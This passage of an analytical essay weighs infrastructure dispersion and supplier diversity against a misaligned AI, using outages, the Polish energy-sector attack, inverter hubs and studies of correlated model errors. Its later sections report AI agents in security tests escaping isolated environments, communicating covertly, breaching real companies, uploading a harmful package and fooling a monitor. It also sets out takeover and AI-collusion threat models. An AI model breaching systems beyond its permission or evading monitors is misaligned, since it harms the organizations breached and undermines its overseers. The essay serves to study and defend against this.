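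A failure the following day suggests that mixing equipment is not always a safeguard. On November 13, a fault in the air traffic authority's communication network stopped nearly all departing US flights for about five hours. It disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, says it found the cause together with its suppliers and the authority. It says that two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent change from copper to fiber made the problem worse and flooded the network with messages. One supplier, HPE, replied that its device did not fail and did exactly what L3Harris had configured it to do (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026).

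If L3Harris is right, the network failed because its equipment was too varied. The two types of router had to work together in one network. If each type had run a separate network, one of the networks might have kept running. Using different products protects a service when any one of them can do the job alone, but it adds ways for the service to fail when they all have to work together.

### Several programs for one blockchain

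Ethereum has applied the monoculture argument more deliberately than most infrastructure. It is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep. Its validators each put down a deposit, take turns adding a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and vote on one another's blocks. A block becomes final, and practically irreversible, once validators with two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. Several teams have written separate programs, called clients, that follow the same rules, and each validator chooses one.

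On December 4, 2025, a bug stopped nearly all the computers running one of these clients, Prysm, from doing their work in time. Some votes from other computers referred to an outdated view of the chain, and Prysm checked them by recalculating past states of the chain, sometimes hundreds of times at once. Voting participation fell as low as 75 percent, and validators missed 248 of 1,344 blocks (18.5 percent) over about four and a half hours (Offchain Labs, *Mainnet postmortems*). *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) reports that the share of missed blocks peaked above 30 percent but the chain never stopped finalizing.

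Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, credits the variety of clients for the small effect on users. If a client with more than a third of the network had failed, the remaining validators could not have reached the two thirds needed to finalize new blocks. Worse, a bug in a client with more than two thirds of the network could finalize an invalid record. A misaligned AI that found a flaw in a client could therefore stop the service if the client ran more than roughly a third of the network, and falsify the record if it ran more than roughly two thirds.

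An earlier failure shows how separately written programs can have the same weakness. On May 12, 2023, participation fell to 30.7 percent. Prysm ran only about a third of the network, but another client, Teku, had also struggled to process a flood of votes for old blocks. Finality stopped for nearly an hour, after a shorter interruption the day before, and then returned without intervention. The table for the seven sites is based on the assumption that flaws in different programs are independent, which is too optimistic when programmers solve the same problem from the same rules.

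A third client, Lighthouse, kept working in 2023 because it discarded the troublesome votes. Prysm's developers had chosen to process them so that their program could find the correct chain if the network split into rival versions. They concluded afterward that Lighthouse's choice was better that day but would have caused trouble in a split. Having both clients was valuable partly because nobody had to predict which emergency would come.

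That variety may be shrinking. Offchain Labs says that after the December failure, Lighthouse may have been running more than 56 percent of the network, about the same share as four sites out of seven. At that share, a Lighthouse bug as serious as Prysm's would be enough to stop finality. The exact share is uncertain. According to *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025), the best remaining data come from relays, which supply validators with ready-made blocks, and the snapshot covers only validators that used one particular relay.

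Szeląg and colleagues noted that a cryptocurrency's nodes can also share a host. In addition, many people reach a blockchain through a company that has its own suppliers. In May 2026, an overheated Amazon data center disrupted Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, for about seven hours, according to CRN. Coinbase's customers depended on a data center that was not part of the currencies' design, though the outage doesn't show how many nodes Amazon hosts, because Coinbase is not a blockchain.

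### Accidents and adversaries

Like the Iberian blackout, these software failures were accidents, and nobody was working against the repairs. Cloudflare's engineers replaced the bad file with an earlier version. Prysm's users only had to change a setting to turn on a better method that the developers had already included in the program.

Even so, finding the cause was often difficult. Cloudflare's file was sometimes good and sometimes bad at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft initially blamed two bugs. About a week later, Microsoft described one defect and three ordinary conditions. L3Harris published its explanation 17 days after the flights stopped, and HPE still disputes where the blame lies. A failure of the same size would probably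 last longer if an adversary were adding to the confusion.

The outages are weaker evidence about how likely such an attack is. In the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures, the harmful file came through a channel that the receiving machines already trusted. An AI outside the supplier would first have to gain control of that channel, and a large supplier can usually afford better defenses than its customers. An AI that the supplier already used to write or approve updates would face far fewer obstacles.

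Outages also show only the damage that shared software can cause, not whether an AI could keep its access to the affected machines. Shared software can help defenders keep an AI out, because a supplier that is still trustworthy can close a flaw on every machine with one update. But if the AI controls the supplier, it can use the same update channel to return to machines that their owners have just cleaned.

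Faster updates carry their own risks. AI models found thousands of software flaws in the months before November 2026, so companies have had to release fixes more often, with less time to prepare them. Deutscher reports that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks as the cause of that month's outages and linked the outages to the increase in patching. Suppliers can limit the harm by sending each update to a small group of machines first. That would catch an update that crashes computers immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, but not a malicious one designed to activate later. The delay also leaves the remaining machines exposed for longer to a flaw that a misaligned AI may be able to find as easily as the defenders did.

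## One AI model inside many operators

Suppose 300 separately owned water companies each buy an assistant that recommends when to run pumps and which pipes to repair, and all the assistants run on one AI model. Much of the companies' decision-making now comes from that model. If it is misaligned, it has access to all 300 companies from the start, and the damage it can do depends mainly on what each company lets it decide.

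A supplier that runs every company's copy of the model in its own data centers can correct or withdraw the model everywhere at once, although withdrawing it would leave all 300 companies without their assistants on the same day. If each company runs its own copy, removing a misaligned model everywhere takes 300 separate decisions.

### How much operators let AI do

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, that AI is becoming essential to running the US power grid, transport and communications. They expect AI to displace human labor gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare the change to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with.

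Some operators are moving AI from supporting roles to direct control of physical equipment. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that some are exploring AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial sites, so he has an interest in warning about AI adoption.

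Surveys suggest that energy companies want to do more with AI than they have managed so far. S&P Global (2026) found that 27 percent of utilities and oil and gas companies had fully integrated AI agents, compared with 18 percent of companies across all industries. The energy companies planned for about a quarter of the AI projects they had funded in the past year to eventually act without human intervention. But they had also ended about a third of their recent AI projects, and an autonomous project may process invoices rather than control pumps.

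Operators seem more cautious about using AI to control the grid itself. T&D World's *Deloitte* describes an April 2026 survey of executives at 60 US utilities, in which the most mature uses of AI were inspecting equipment, detecting faults early and managing outages. Verdantix's *Market Insight* likewise finds that utilities are adopting AI quickly for forecasting and planning but seldom for autonomous control in real time. A misaligned model in an advisory role could not open a switch, but it could fail to report a fault or influence which lines crews repair first.

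The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 British financial firms in 2026, and 105 answered questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the 105 had deployed agents, 46 percent had agents that could act within predefined rules, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to have agents executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes within a year.

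Many operators have installed AI, but few let it make the final decision. That protection could shrink quickly, because an operator can widen an agent's permissions much faster than it can replace a control system.

### How few suppliers there are

Dispersed ownership gives less independence if the owners all buy from the same few companies. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 76 percent of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57 percent from Google and 35 percent from Anthropic. The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so many firms use more than one supplier. Nearly half of the 130 regulators in the survey also used OpenAI's models, so a regulator and the banks it supervises may depend on the same company.

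The computers that run the models have few suppliers too. In 2024, the three largest cloud providers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that British financial firms named, and the three largest model providers accounted for 44 percent of the model providers, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). By 2026 the top three had 79 percent of cloud and computing relationships, though the two surveys had different respondents. Outside companies supplied 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered highly material to their business, up from 35 percent.

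Only 24 percent of firms in the British survey said they understood their outside suppliers' systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article about the survey. A firm in that position would probably learn that a model was misaligned from the supplier or from the damage the model caused.

Other sectors have less precise figures. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) argues that a handful of companies build the models that other US sectors depend on. It recommends that the president designate AI as critical infrastructure, partly so that the government can map these dependencies. About half of the energy companies in S&P Global's survey had developed some AI internally, but an internal system can still run on an outside model, as it does at 63 percent of the financial firms in the survey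 by Garvey and colleagues. Utility Dive reports that New York's utility regulator has ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses. If the inventory also named the underlying models, it would show how many utilities depend on the same one.

### When a better model makes worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that operators can be worse off sharing a model that is more accurate than their own methods, even in normal conditions.

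In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates independently, or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that for any level of staff accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would prefer whatever the other did, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms relied on staff.

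The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. And the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's relative likelihood by 0.5 for staff and 0.46 for the algorithm. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 60 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for staff. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, their two hires are worth an average of 2.47 in total, compared with 2.48 if both use staff. The firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, when an independent ranking would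 have been more useful.

The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and it depends on the firms competing for the same candidates. Two utilities that use the same model to decide which of their own transformers to replace don't compete this way, so a more accurate model should improve the average decision at both. But they lose the chance to make their mistakes at different times, which matters because utilities lend one another repair crews and a utility in trouble has none to spare.

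Raghavan has since co-written a partial defense of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Critics worry that if every employer uses the same algorithm, anyone rejected by one employer will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss from monoculture in another model of hiring and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

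These defenses do not transfer well to infrastructure, where the number of failures is not fixed and all 300 water companies could fail on the same day. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that problems may be easier to detect and correct when every outcome comes from one algorithm, which does apply to infrastructure. Testers who found a dangerous tendency in one copy of the water companies' model would learn something about every copy. This advantage would be smaller if the model could recognize a test and behave well during it.

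### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked at the questions both models got wrong, because two good models would agree on most of the others anyway.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
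|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and designs. This is a problem for operators, who want the most accurate models. However, random guessing is a weak baseline for comparison. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone who takes the test, so part of the agreement may come from the questions.

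It can be hard to tell whether two products are independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator that bought both for safety might in effect be relying on a single model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. It compared the errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 means that the errors always rise and fall together and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training raised the average slightly, to 0.78. If the models' errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces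 the variance of the error by only about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent for three independent forecasts.

The study contrasts this with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. That range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions, so the gap could be smaller in a direct comparison.

Both studies measured models' mistakes rather than their aims. Two models may share factual errors because they learned from the same texts, yet have different aims because their developers trained their behavior separately. Correlated errors make correlated misalignment more plausible, but they are indirect evidence of it.

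### What a second supplier can do

A second supplier is most clearly useful when the first one stops operating. About half of National Health Service trusts in England have access to AI tools that help doctors review chest X-rays. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* considers what would happen to such services if a critical provider failed financially. A hospital with another working tool, or enough radiologists, could carry on. Lee advises industrial operators to be able to run without AI when necessary, which would also protect them if every supplier's model had the same flaw.

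Operators can also use one model to check another. Suppose each of two models fails to notice a dangerous instruction with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between their failures. The chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 10 percent and the failures are independent, both models miss the same 1 percent of dangerous instructions. With the correlation of 0.77 from the forecasting study, both miss the same 7.9 percent, so the second model adds little protection. The forecasting figure may not apply to safety checks, but the example shows how much the second model's value depends on independent failures.

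Kim and colleagues tested a related use, having one model grade other models' answers. The grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Some graders especially overrated models from their own company. Comparing the grader's marks with known answers can show how large this error is, and choosing a grader from a different company should reduce it.

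Checks between models are still worth having, because a disagreement can alert an operator to an error even when neither model is right. In the Helm collection, when two models were both wrong, they gave different answers 40 percent of the time.

How operators divide the work among suppliers matters as much as how many suppliers they have. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 20 percent chance of selling a misaligned model, independently of the others. The chance that all three models are misaligned is 0.8 percent, but the chance that at least one is misaligned is 49 percent. If each model controls a third of the water companies, adding the second and third suppliers reduces the likely damage from any one bad model but makes it more likely that some companies have one. If every important action needs the approval of all three models, a single aligned model can block a harmful action, but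 any one model can also block an action the operator needs.

Hedden and Raghavan discuss combining several algorithms into one "ensemble". This could work at least as well as using them separately, though they are unsure whether it is practical. An ensemble would also create a new central authority, because whoever controlled how it combined the algorithms' answers would have power over every operator that used it.

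### Acting alike and acting together

Copies of a model can cause simultaneous failures without coordinating. If 300 copies underestimate demand in extreme heat, a single heat wave will expose the flaw at every company, and blocking communication between the copies will not help. Copies coordinate when they adjust their behavior to one another in pursuit of an aim. In that case, limiting communication might help, but replacing some copies with a different model would help only if the new model refused to take part.

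The evidence for shared flaws is much stronger than the evidence for coordination, which is thin. Kim and colleagues measured shared flaws across hundreds of models, and copies of one model should have even more in common. Anthropic found no attempt at coordination in the 2026 incidents involving Claude models.

In a Wharton business school simulation described by 凤凰网, AI trading programs could gradually arrive at price manipulation without communicating, by repeatedly responding to one another's trades. The result comes from simulated markets where each program can see the effects of the others' actions, but it still suggests that monitoring messages between AI systems would not catch every harmful pattern.

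Nobody has observed separately developed AI systems conspiring against people, so the debate about whether they would is based on argument. Buterin hoped that independent defenders could limit a misaligned AI, and his readers and critics, including Kokotajlo, debated this at length. One objection was that even if there were hundreds of AI companies, they would train their systems with similar methods and data, so all the systems might be misaligned. In the scenario Buterin was answering, the best AIs are also allied and would supply the defensive technology, so they could withhold it or provide poor versions.

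Another critic argued that separate misaligned systems might overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. A defender of the more hopeful view asked why they would side with one another instead of with people, since a single system that made a deal with humans could expose the rest. Humans could also back their promises with courts and laws, whereas systems plotting to seize power would be lying and breaking the law, and so would have less reason to trust one another.

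The critic replied that the AI systems would not need to trust each other if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power afterward. The critic added that people might never make an AI a good enough offer, and that beyond some level of AI ability, people might be unable to tell which system's accusations were true. The defender conceded that people might fail to organize such deals, but thought that a few people could make a credible offer and that an AI with limited wants might accept a small share of future resources. The critic doubted that a few people could give an AI lasting bargaining power without a government's help.

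The participants also discussed whether a government could buy military AI from several companies, so that no single system controlled all its forces. One reply was that this would slow the government down in a race with China, and that officials who already trusted the leading company's AI would see little reason to buy from others. Kokotajlo asked Buterin and the defender of deals to write scenarios in which their approaches succeed.

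The critics' case is strongest for systems far more capable than people, which could find ways to communicate and make accusations that nobody could check. For less capable systems, the chance that one would expose another is a better reason to use several suppliers. That reason is stronger if at least one system is aligned, because it would expose the others without needing a deal. This is less likely when companies train their models in similar ways, and buying from more companies does not change how they train them.

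## Many small sites as entry points

An AI that no operator has installed must get into infrastructure from outside, and spreading a service over more sites gives it more places to try. How much this helps depends on how many sites the AI must enter to cause a particular kind of harm.

The earlier service with seven sites stopped only if four or more failed, which had a chance of 0.27 percent when each site failed independently with a probability of 0.1. Suppose instead that an intruder has a 10 percent chance of getting into each site, and that one site is enough to do the harm. The chance that all seven keep the intruder out is 0.9⁷, so the chance that at least one lets it in is

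1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52,

or 52 percent. If everything were at one site with the same defenses, the chance would be 10 percent.

| Sites needed for the harm | Everything at one site | Seven independent sites | Seven sites with one shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 10% | 52% | 10% |
| At least four | 10% | 0.27% | 10% |
| All seven | 10% | 0.00001% | 10% |

In the last column, an intruder gets into all of the sites or none, perhaps because they all use the same password, so seven sites are no better or worse than one.

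A misaligned AI needs to compromise only one site if every site keeps a copy of the same confidential records, or if any site gives access to a network that they all share. One site is also enough if the AI only wants somewhere to leave a copy of itself. To stop a service, it usually has to disable many sites, because the remaining sites can take over the work of the first few to fail.

Some harms grow with each site breached. Suppose seven clinics each hold only their own patients' records, and an intruder has an independent 10 percent chance of breaching each one. On average the intruder gets 10 percent of the records, the same as if one equally vulnerable center held them all. But the center has a 10 percent chance of losing everything, while the clinics have a 52 percent chance of losing something and almost no chance of losing everything. Many people would prefer the clinics, even though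 some theft is much more likely.

Better defenses at each site could make up for the greater number of sites. To keep the chance of at least one break-in at 10 percent, each of seven sites would have to reduce its chance to 1.5 percent, and each of 30 sites to 0.35 percent. Each small site would therefore need much stronger defenses than one large site, usually with less money.

### Thirty farms in Poland

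On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to destroy data and equipment at several Polish companies. Their targets included at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, a national team that responds to computer security incidents, concluded in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* a month later that the same attackers were behind all of it.

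The attackers damaged equipment in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Local grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attackers' access might have let them interrupt generation too. CERT Polska says the Polish grid would have remained stable at the time even if all 30 farms had stopped.

The attackers gained access to many sites but did little damage to the power supply, as one would expect if serious damage requires access to more than 30 sites. The loss of remote control could have mattered more during an emergency. In Spain and Portugal, small generators that operators could not control made it harder to restart the grid.

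The large heat and power plant had better protection than the farms. Intruders had been exploring its network and stealing information since the spring, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same people who attacked in December. When the attackers tried to erase the plant's data, its security software blocked them, and customers did not lose heat.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. It shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and the heat supply continued.

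The 30 farms were far from independent obstacles, because they had much in common. Their substations were of a type that operators manage remotely, normally with no staff on site. All had the same make of security device, and some of those devices had known flaws that went unfixed for long periods. Other equipment came from a few manufacturers, and much of it still had the passwords set at the factory or during installation. CERT Polska adds that companies in the industry often reuse passwords at several facilities.

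Small differences between sites protected some equipment. The attackers failed to get into control computers that had a different password, and those computers were not damaged. Polish grid operators also usually require farms to communicate with them through a restricted type of connection, which makes an intruder at a farm less likely to reach the operator's own network. Without that restriction, attackers might have been able to carry out a much more serious attack through a single farm.

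The attack on the smaller plant relied partly on a network configuration error. CERT Polska surveyed organizations with similar systems and found that the same error was common in Poland, and it believes other countries have it too. Separate owners can make the same mistake without sharing a supplier, for example because installers follow the same habits.

### Millions of devices and a dozen manufacturers

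Rooftop solar systems are much smaller than the Polish farms. If a typical home system produces 5 kW, it takes 600,000 to produce 3 GW. Breaking into that many systems one at a time would be a huge task even for an AI. But the systems connect to the grid through inverters, and the companies that make the inverters can often reach all of their products over the internet.

According to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026), the world has almost 3,000 GW of solar capacity, which supplies nearly 9 percent of its electricity, and all of it depends on inverters. Manufacturers access inverters remotely to update their software. Installers may also have access, as may aggregators, companies that coordinate many small devices to help balance the grid. Each of these companies is a hub for many devices, even though the devices have separate owners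 and rarely communicate with one another.

SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), written by the consultancy DNV for the European solar industry's association, gives the most detailed public estimate of how much capacity these hubs control. DNV's simulations suggest that a targeted attack that took control of 3 GW could have "significant implications" for Europe's grid. More than a dozen manufacturers each control well over 3 GW of installed inverters. According to the trade publication PV Tech, some large manufacturers control tens of gigawatts, in some cases spread over thousands of small sites.

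The calculation for a single fallen site therefore applies to the manufacturers, regardless of the number of rooftops. If any one of 12 companies would be enough, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing control of its systems in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 11 percent.

The 3 GW figure is only a rough guide. PV Tech goes further than DNV and reports that a sudden change above that level could cause widespread blackouts, but the effect would depend on the state of the grid. Spain had lost just over 2.5 GW when the Iberian grid began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and the main problem there was voltage. DNV also assumes, based on the weak access controls it has seen in the industry, that anyone with remote access to an inverter can start it, stop it, change its settings and replace its software. This will not be true of every installation.

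SolarPower Europe also argues that small generators can make a grid more secure by reducing its dependence on a few large facilities. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a single American substation. Nobody could do comparable harm by shooting at rooftop panels. The argument is convincing for physical attacks, but it holds for software attacks only if no company can control a large share of the panels at once.

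Governments have mainly worried about the manufacturers' home countries. In 2025, China had about 80 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity for solar and battery inverters. A European Commission spokesperson warned that remote shutdowns could lead to "countrywide blackouts", according to Euronext. In April 2026, the Commission barred EU-funded projects from using inverters from "high-risk" countries. The rule took effect in November for grid-connected projects, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the restriction.

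Changing inverter suppliers is fairly cheap for large solar projects. Euronews (2026) reports that inverters make up about 5 percent of the cost of a large installation, and that the Commission estimates switching would raise the total by less than 2 percent. For homes, the IEA estimates an increase of 3 to 4 percent for one common type of inverter and about 20 percent for some others.

But the rule will probably miss many of the devices that matter here. The IEA expects it to apply directly only to large projects with EU funding, which would leave out most rooftop systems. Officials told Euronews that the rule was a first step and that measures for equipment already in use might follow. Lithuania has gone further by restricting remote control of inverters, and since May 2026 its rules have covered existing installations as well as new ones.

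A country's relations with China have little bearing on the risk from a misaligned AI. Replacing a Chinese manufacturer that can remotely control 10 GW of capacity with a European one that can do the same leaves an equally large hub in place. Another of SolarPower Europe's proposals fits this risk better. It would require every company with remote control over more than a critical amount of capacity to meet strict security standards, wherever the company is based. Langerová, a researcher quoted in PV Tech, also considers remote access and the cloud systems behind the inverters to be the main danger.

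### AI models in real companies' systems

The Polish attack and the debate over inverters concern human attackers. Between July and September 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had entered real organizations' systems during security tests. The developers had asked the models to break into test targets, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, so the incidents are better evidence about which systems AI models can enter than about which they would choose to attack.

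OpenAI reported the first case on July 21. Its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had breached another organization (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May.

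Anthropic, Meta and Google had all hired the same testing company, Irregular, whose test environments had internet access by mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the same security problems had led to the incidents with Gemini and with other developers' models. This was a common-mode failure at competing companies. Irregular says it has since fixed all known problems on its side.

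The developers disagree about whether their models were misaligned. Google said that Gemini's behavior was not misalignment and had caused no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Gemini had stopped when it recognized that the systems belonged to real companies. Anthropic initially considered its incidents closer to an operational failure, but after a longer investigation it concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

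One of Anthropic's models also stopped its attack after realizing that the target was real. But when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued, so the first result may have been luck.

Anthropic's findings are discouraging for small sites. Its models needed only basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords, to enter the three organizations in its first report. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before it entered one company's system. An intruder with an independent one in 9,000 chance of entering each target would have a 63 percent chance of entering at least one after 9,000 attempts. A human team might not think those odds were worth the effort, but an AI model can keep trying at little extra cost.

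Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The developers were also slow to notice. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a separate case in which models it had deliberately given internet access took harmful actions against real people and organizations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026). Its quick response suggests that stopping an intrusion can be much easier than noticing one, at least when the responders also control the computers that run the model.

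The harm Anthropic described was limited. The most serious intrusion reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. The systems in these accounts were mostly online services such as websites and databases, so the incidents don't show whether the same models could enter or damage the control equipment of a power station or waterworks.

### Repairs across many owners

Many small sites have nobody to notice and fix security weaknesses. The Polish substations had no staff on site. The person formally responsible for a rooftop solar system is often a homeowner, who has probably never thought about its security. SolarPower Europe points out that EU rules place most security duties on a system's operator and assume that the operator is a professional. Many systems are too small for the strictest rules to apply, and the manufacturers and installers with remote access to them do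 not have to meet the usual requirements for operators of critical infrastructure.

Industry panelists told PV Tech that large solar plants are well protected, partly because their owners have to address security risks to get financing.

Suppose a manufacturer releases a repair for a serious flaw, and each owner independently has a 95 percent chance of installing it within a month. Even at this high rate, about 15 of 300 owners would still have the flaw in their systems after a month. The chance that every owner had installed the repair would be 21 percent with 30 owners and about one in five million with 300. Fifteen unrepaired systems hardly matter if the harm requires a majority of the sites, but an intruder who needs only one site could use any of them.

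A large provider can sometimes fix a problem for all its users at once. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model uploaded a harmful program to PyPI, a public library from which people install software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, which prevented further downloads from the library without users having to do anything. But 15 systems had already run the program, and removing it from PyPI did not repair them.

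Removing remote access to inverters would protect them from a compromised manufacturer but leave many of them unrepaired for years. Any shared update system involves the same trade-off. SolarPower Europe proposes keeping remote access but requiring better security at the companies that have it, which is probably the better choice unless someone else can maintain the devices.

Dispersion gives defenders one advantage, because an intruder who tries many sites has more chances to be noticed. If each of 30 sites has a 5 percent chance of detecting an attempt, the chance that at least one does is 79 percent. One alert owner could then warn the rest, though the organizations that failed to notice Anthropic's models could not have done so. Warnings help only if the owners can share them and act on them before the intruder has finished.

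### The cost of attack and defense

Baran's defense was to make an enemy pay for every station it destroyed. A simple way to express the cost of attacking *n* sites is

*F* + *cn*,

where *F* is the work needed to find a weakness and *c* is the extra work at each site. Suppose *F* is 100 hours and *c* is 10. Attacking 30 sites with the same weakness then takes 400 hours of work. If every site is different, the attacker has to pay *F* each time, and the total rises to 3,300 hours.

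An AI can shorten the attack by running many copies at once. With 30 copies working in parallel, the 30 different sites would take 110 hours, the same as a single site. The total work would still be 3,300 hours, and the AI would need enough computing power to do it. Variety among sites therefore increases the total work without necessarily slowing the attack, so defenders may have less time to respond than they expect.

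About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR (2026), an independent evaluator that investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They were among roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a way to communicate. This is much stronger evidence of coordination between copies than the Claude incidents, in which each model worked alone. However, the agents attacked a single company, so the case does not show what resources they would need to attack many separate sites.

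Security experts disagree about how much AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) argues that AI models are now very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, mostly without human help, and are improving alarmingly fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the whole internet.

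Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called that "not a credible warning". He objected that Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, or how the network of hijacked computers would survive and escape law enforcement. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several other experts who think established security methods can largely control the threat. Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official, recommends monitoring AI agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behavior, and accepts some loss of speed and capability. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, also says that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome.

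The incidents give the skeptics considerable support. Anthropic's models succeeded because of basic weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. In Poland, some computers survived because they had a different password, and ordinary security software protected the large heat plant. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

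But the fundamentals protect only the sites that apply them. A large company can hire people to apply them everywhere and discipline departments that ignore them. Nobody has that authority over thousands of small owners, and the basic weaknesses in the Polish farms show what can happen as a result. The skeptics' argument is therefore stronger for well-run central facilities than for scattered sites, which people often expect to be safer.

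More capable models may also rely less on basic security mistakes. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment by using a flaw that nobody had known about, so diligent patching could not have closed it. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as AI agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

Defenders use AI too. The OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) reports that Google found criminals using AI to prepare an attack they meant to repeat against many targets, and stopped it. One large company's vigilance may have protected many smaller ones. AI can also make it easier to examine large amounts of material. To look for further incidents, Anthropic ran an automatic search over about 481 million records of its models' activity, and Claude then reviewed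 the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found no other cases as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about.

AI monitors also make mistakes. A narrower AI search had missed Anthropic's fourth incident. When Anthropic tested a newer kind of monitor on the records of the PyPI incident, the monitor raised no alarm because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the situation was a simulation. A misaligned AI trying to deceive a monitor could presumably succeed more often.

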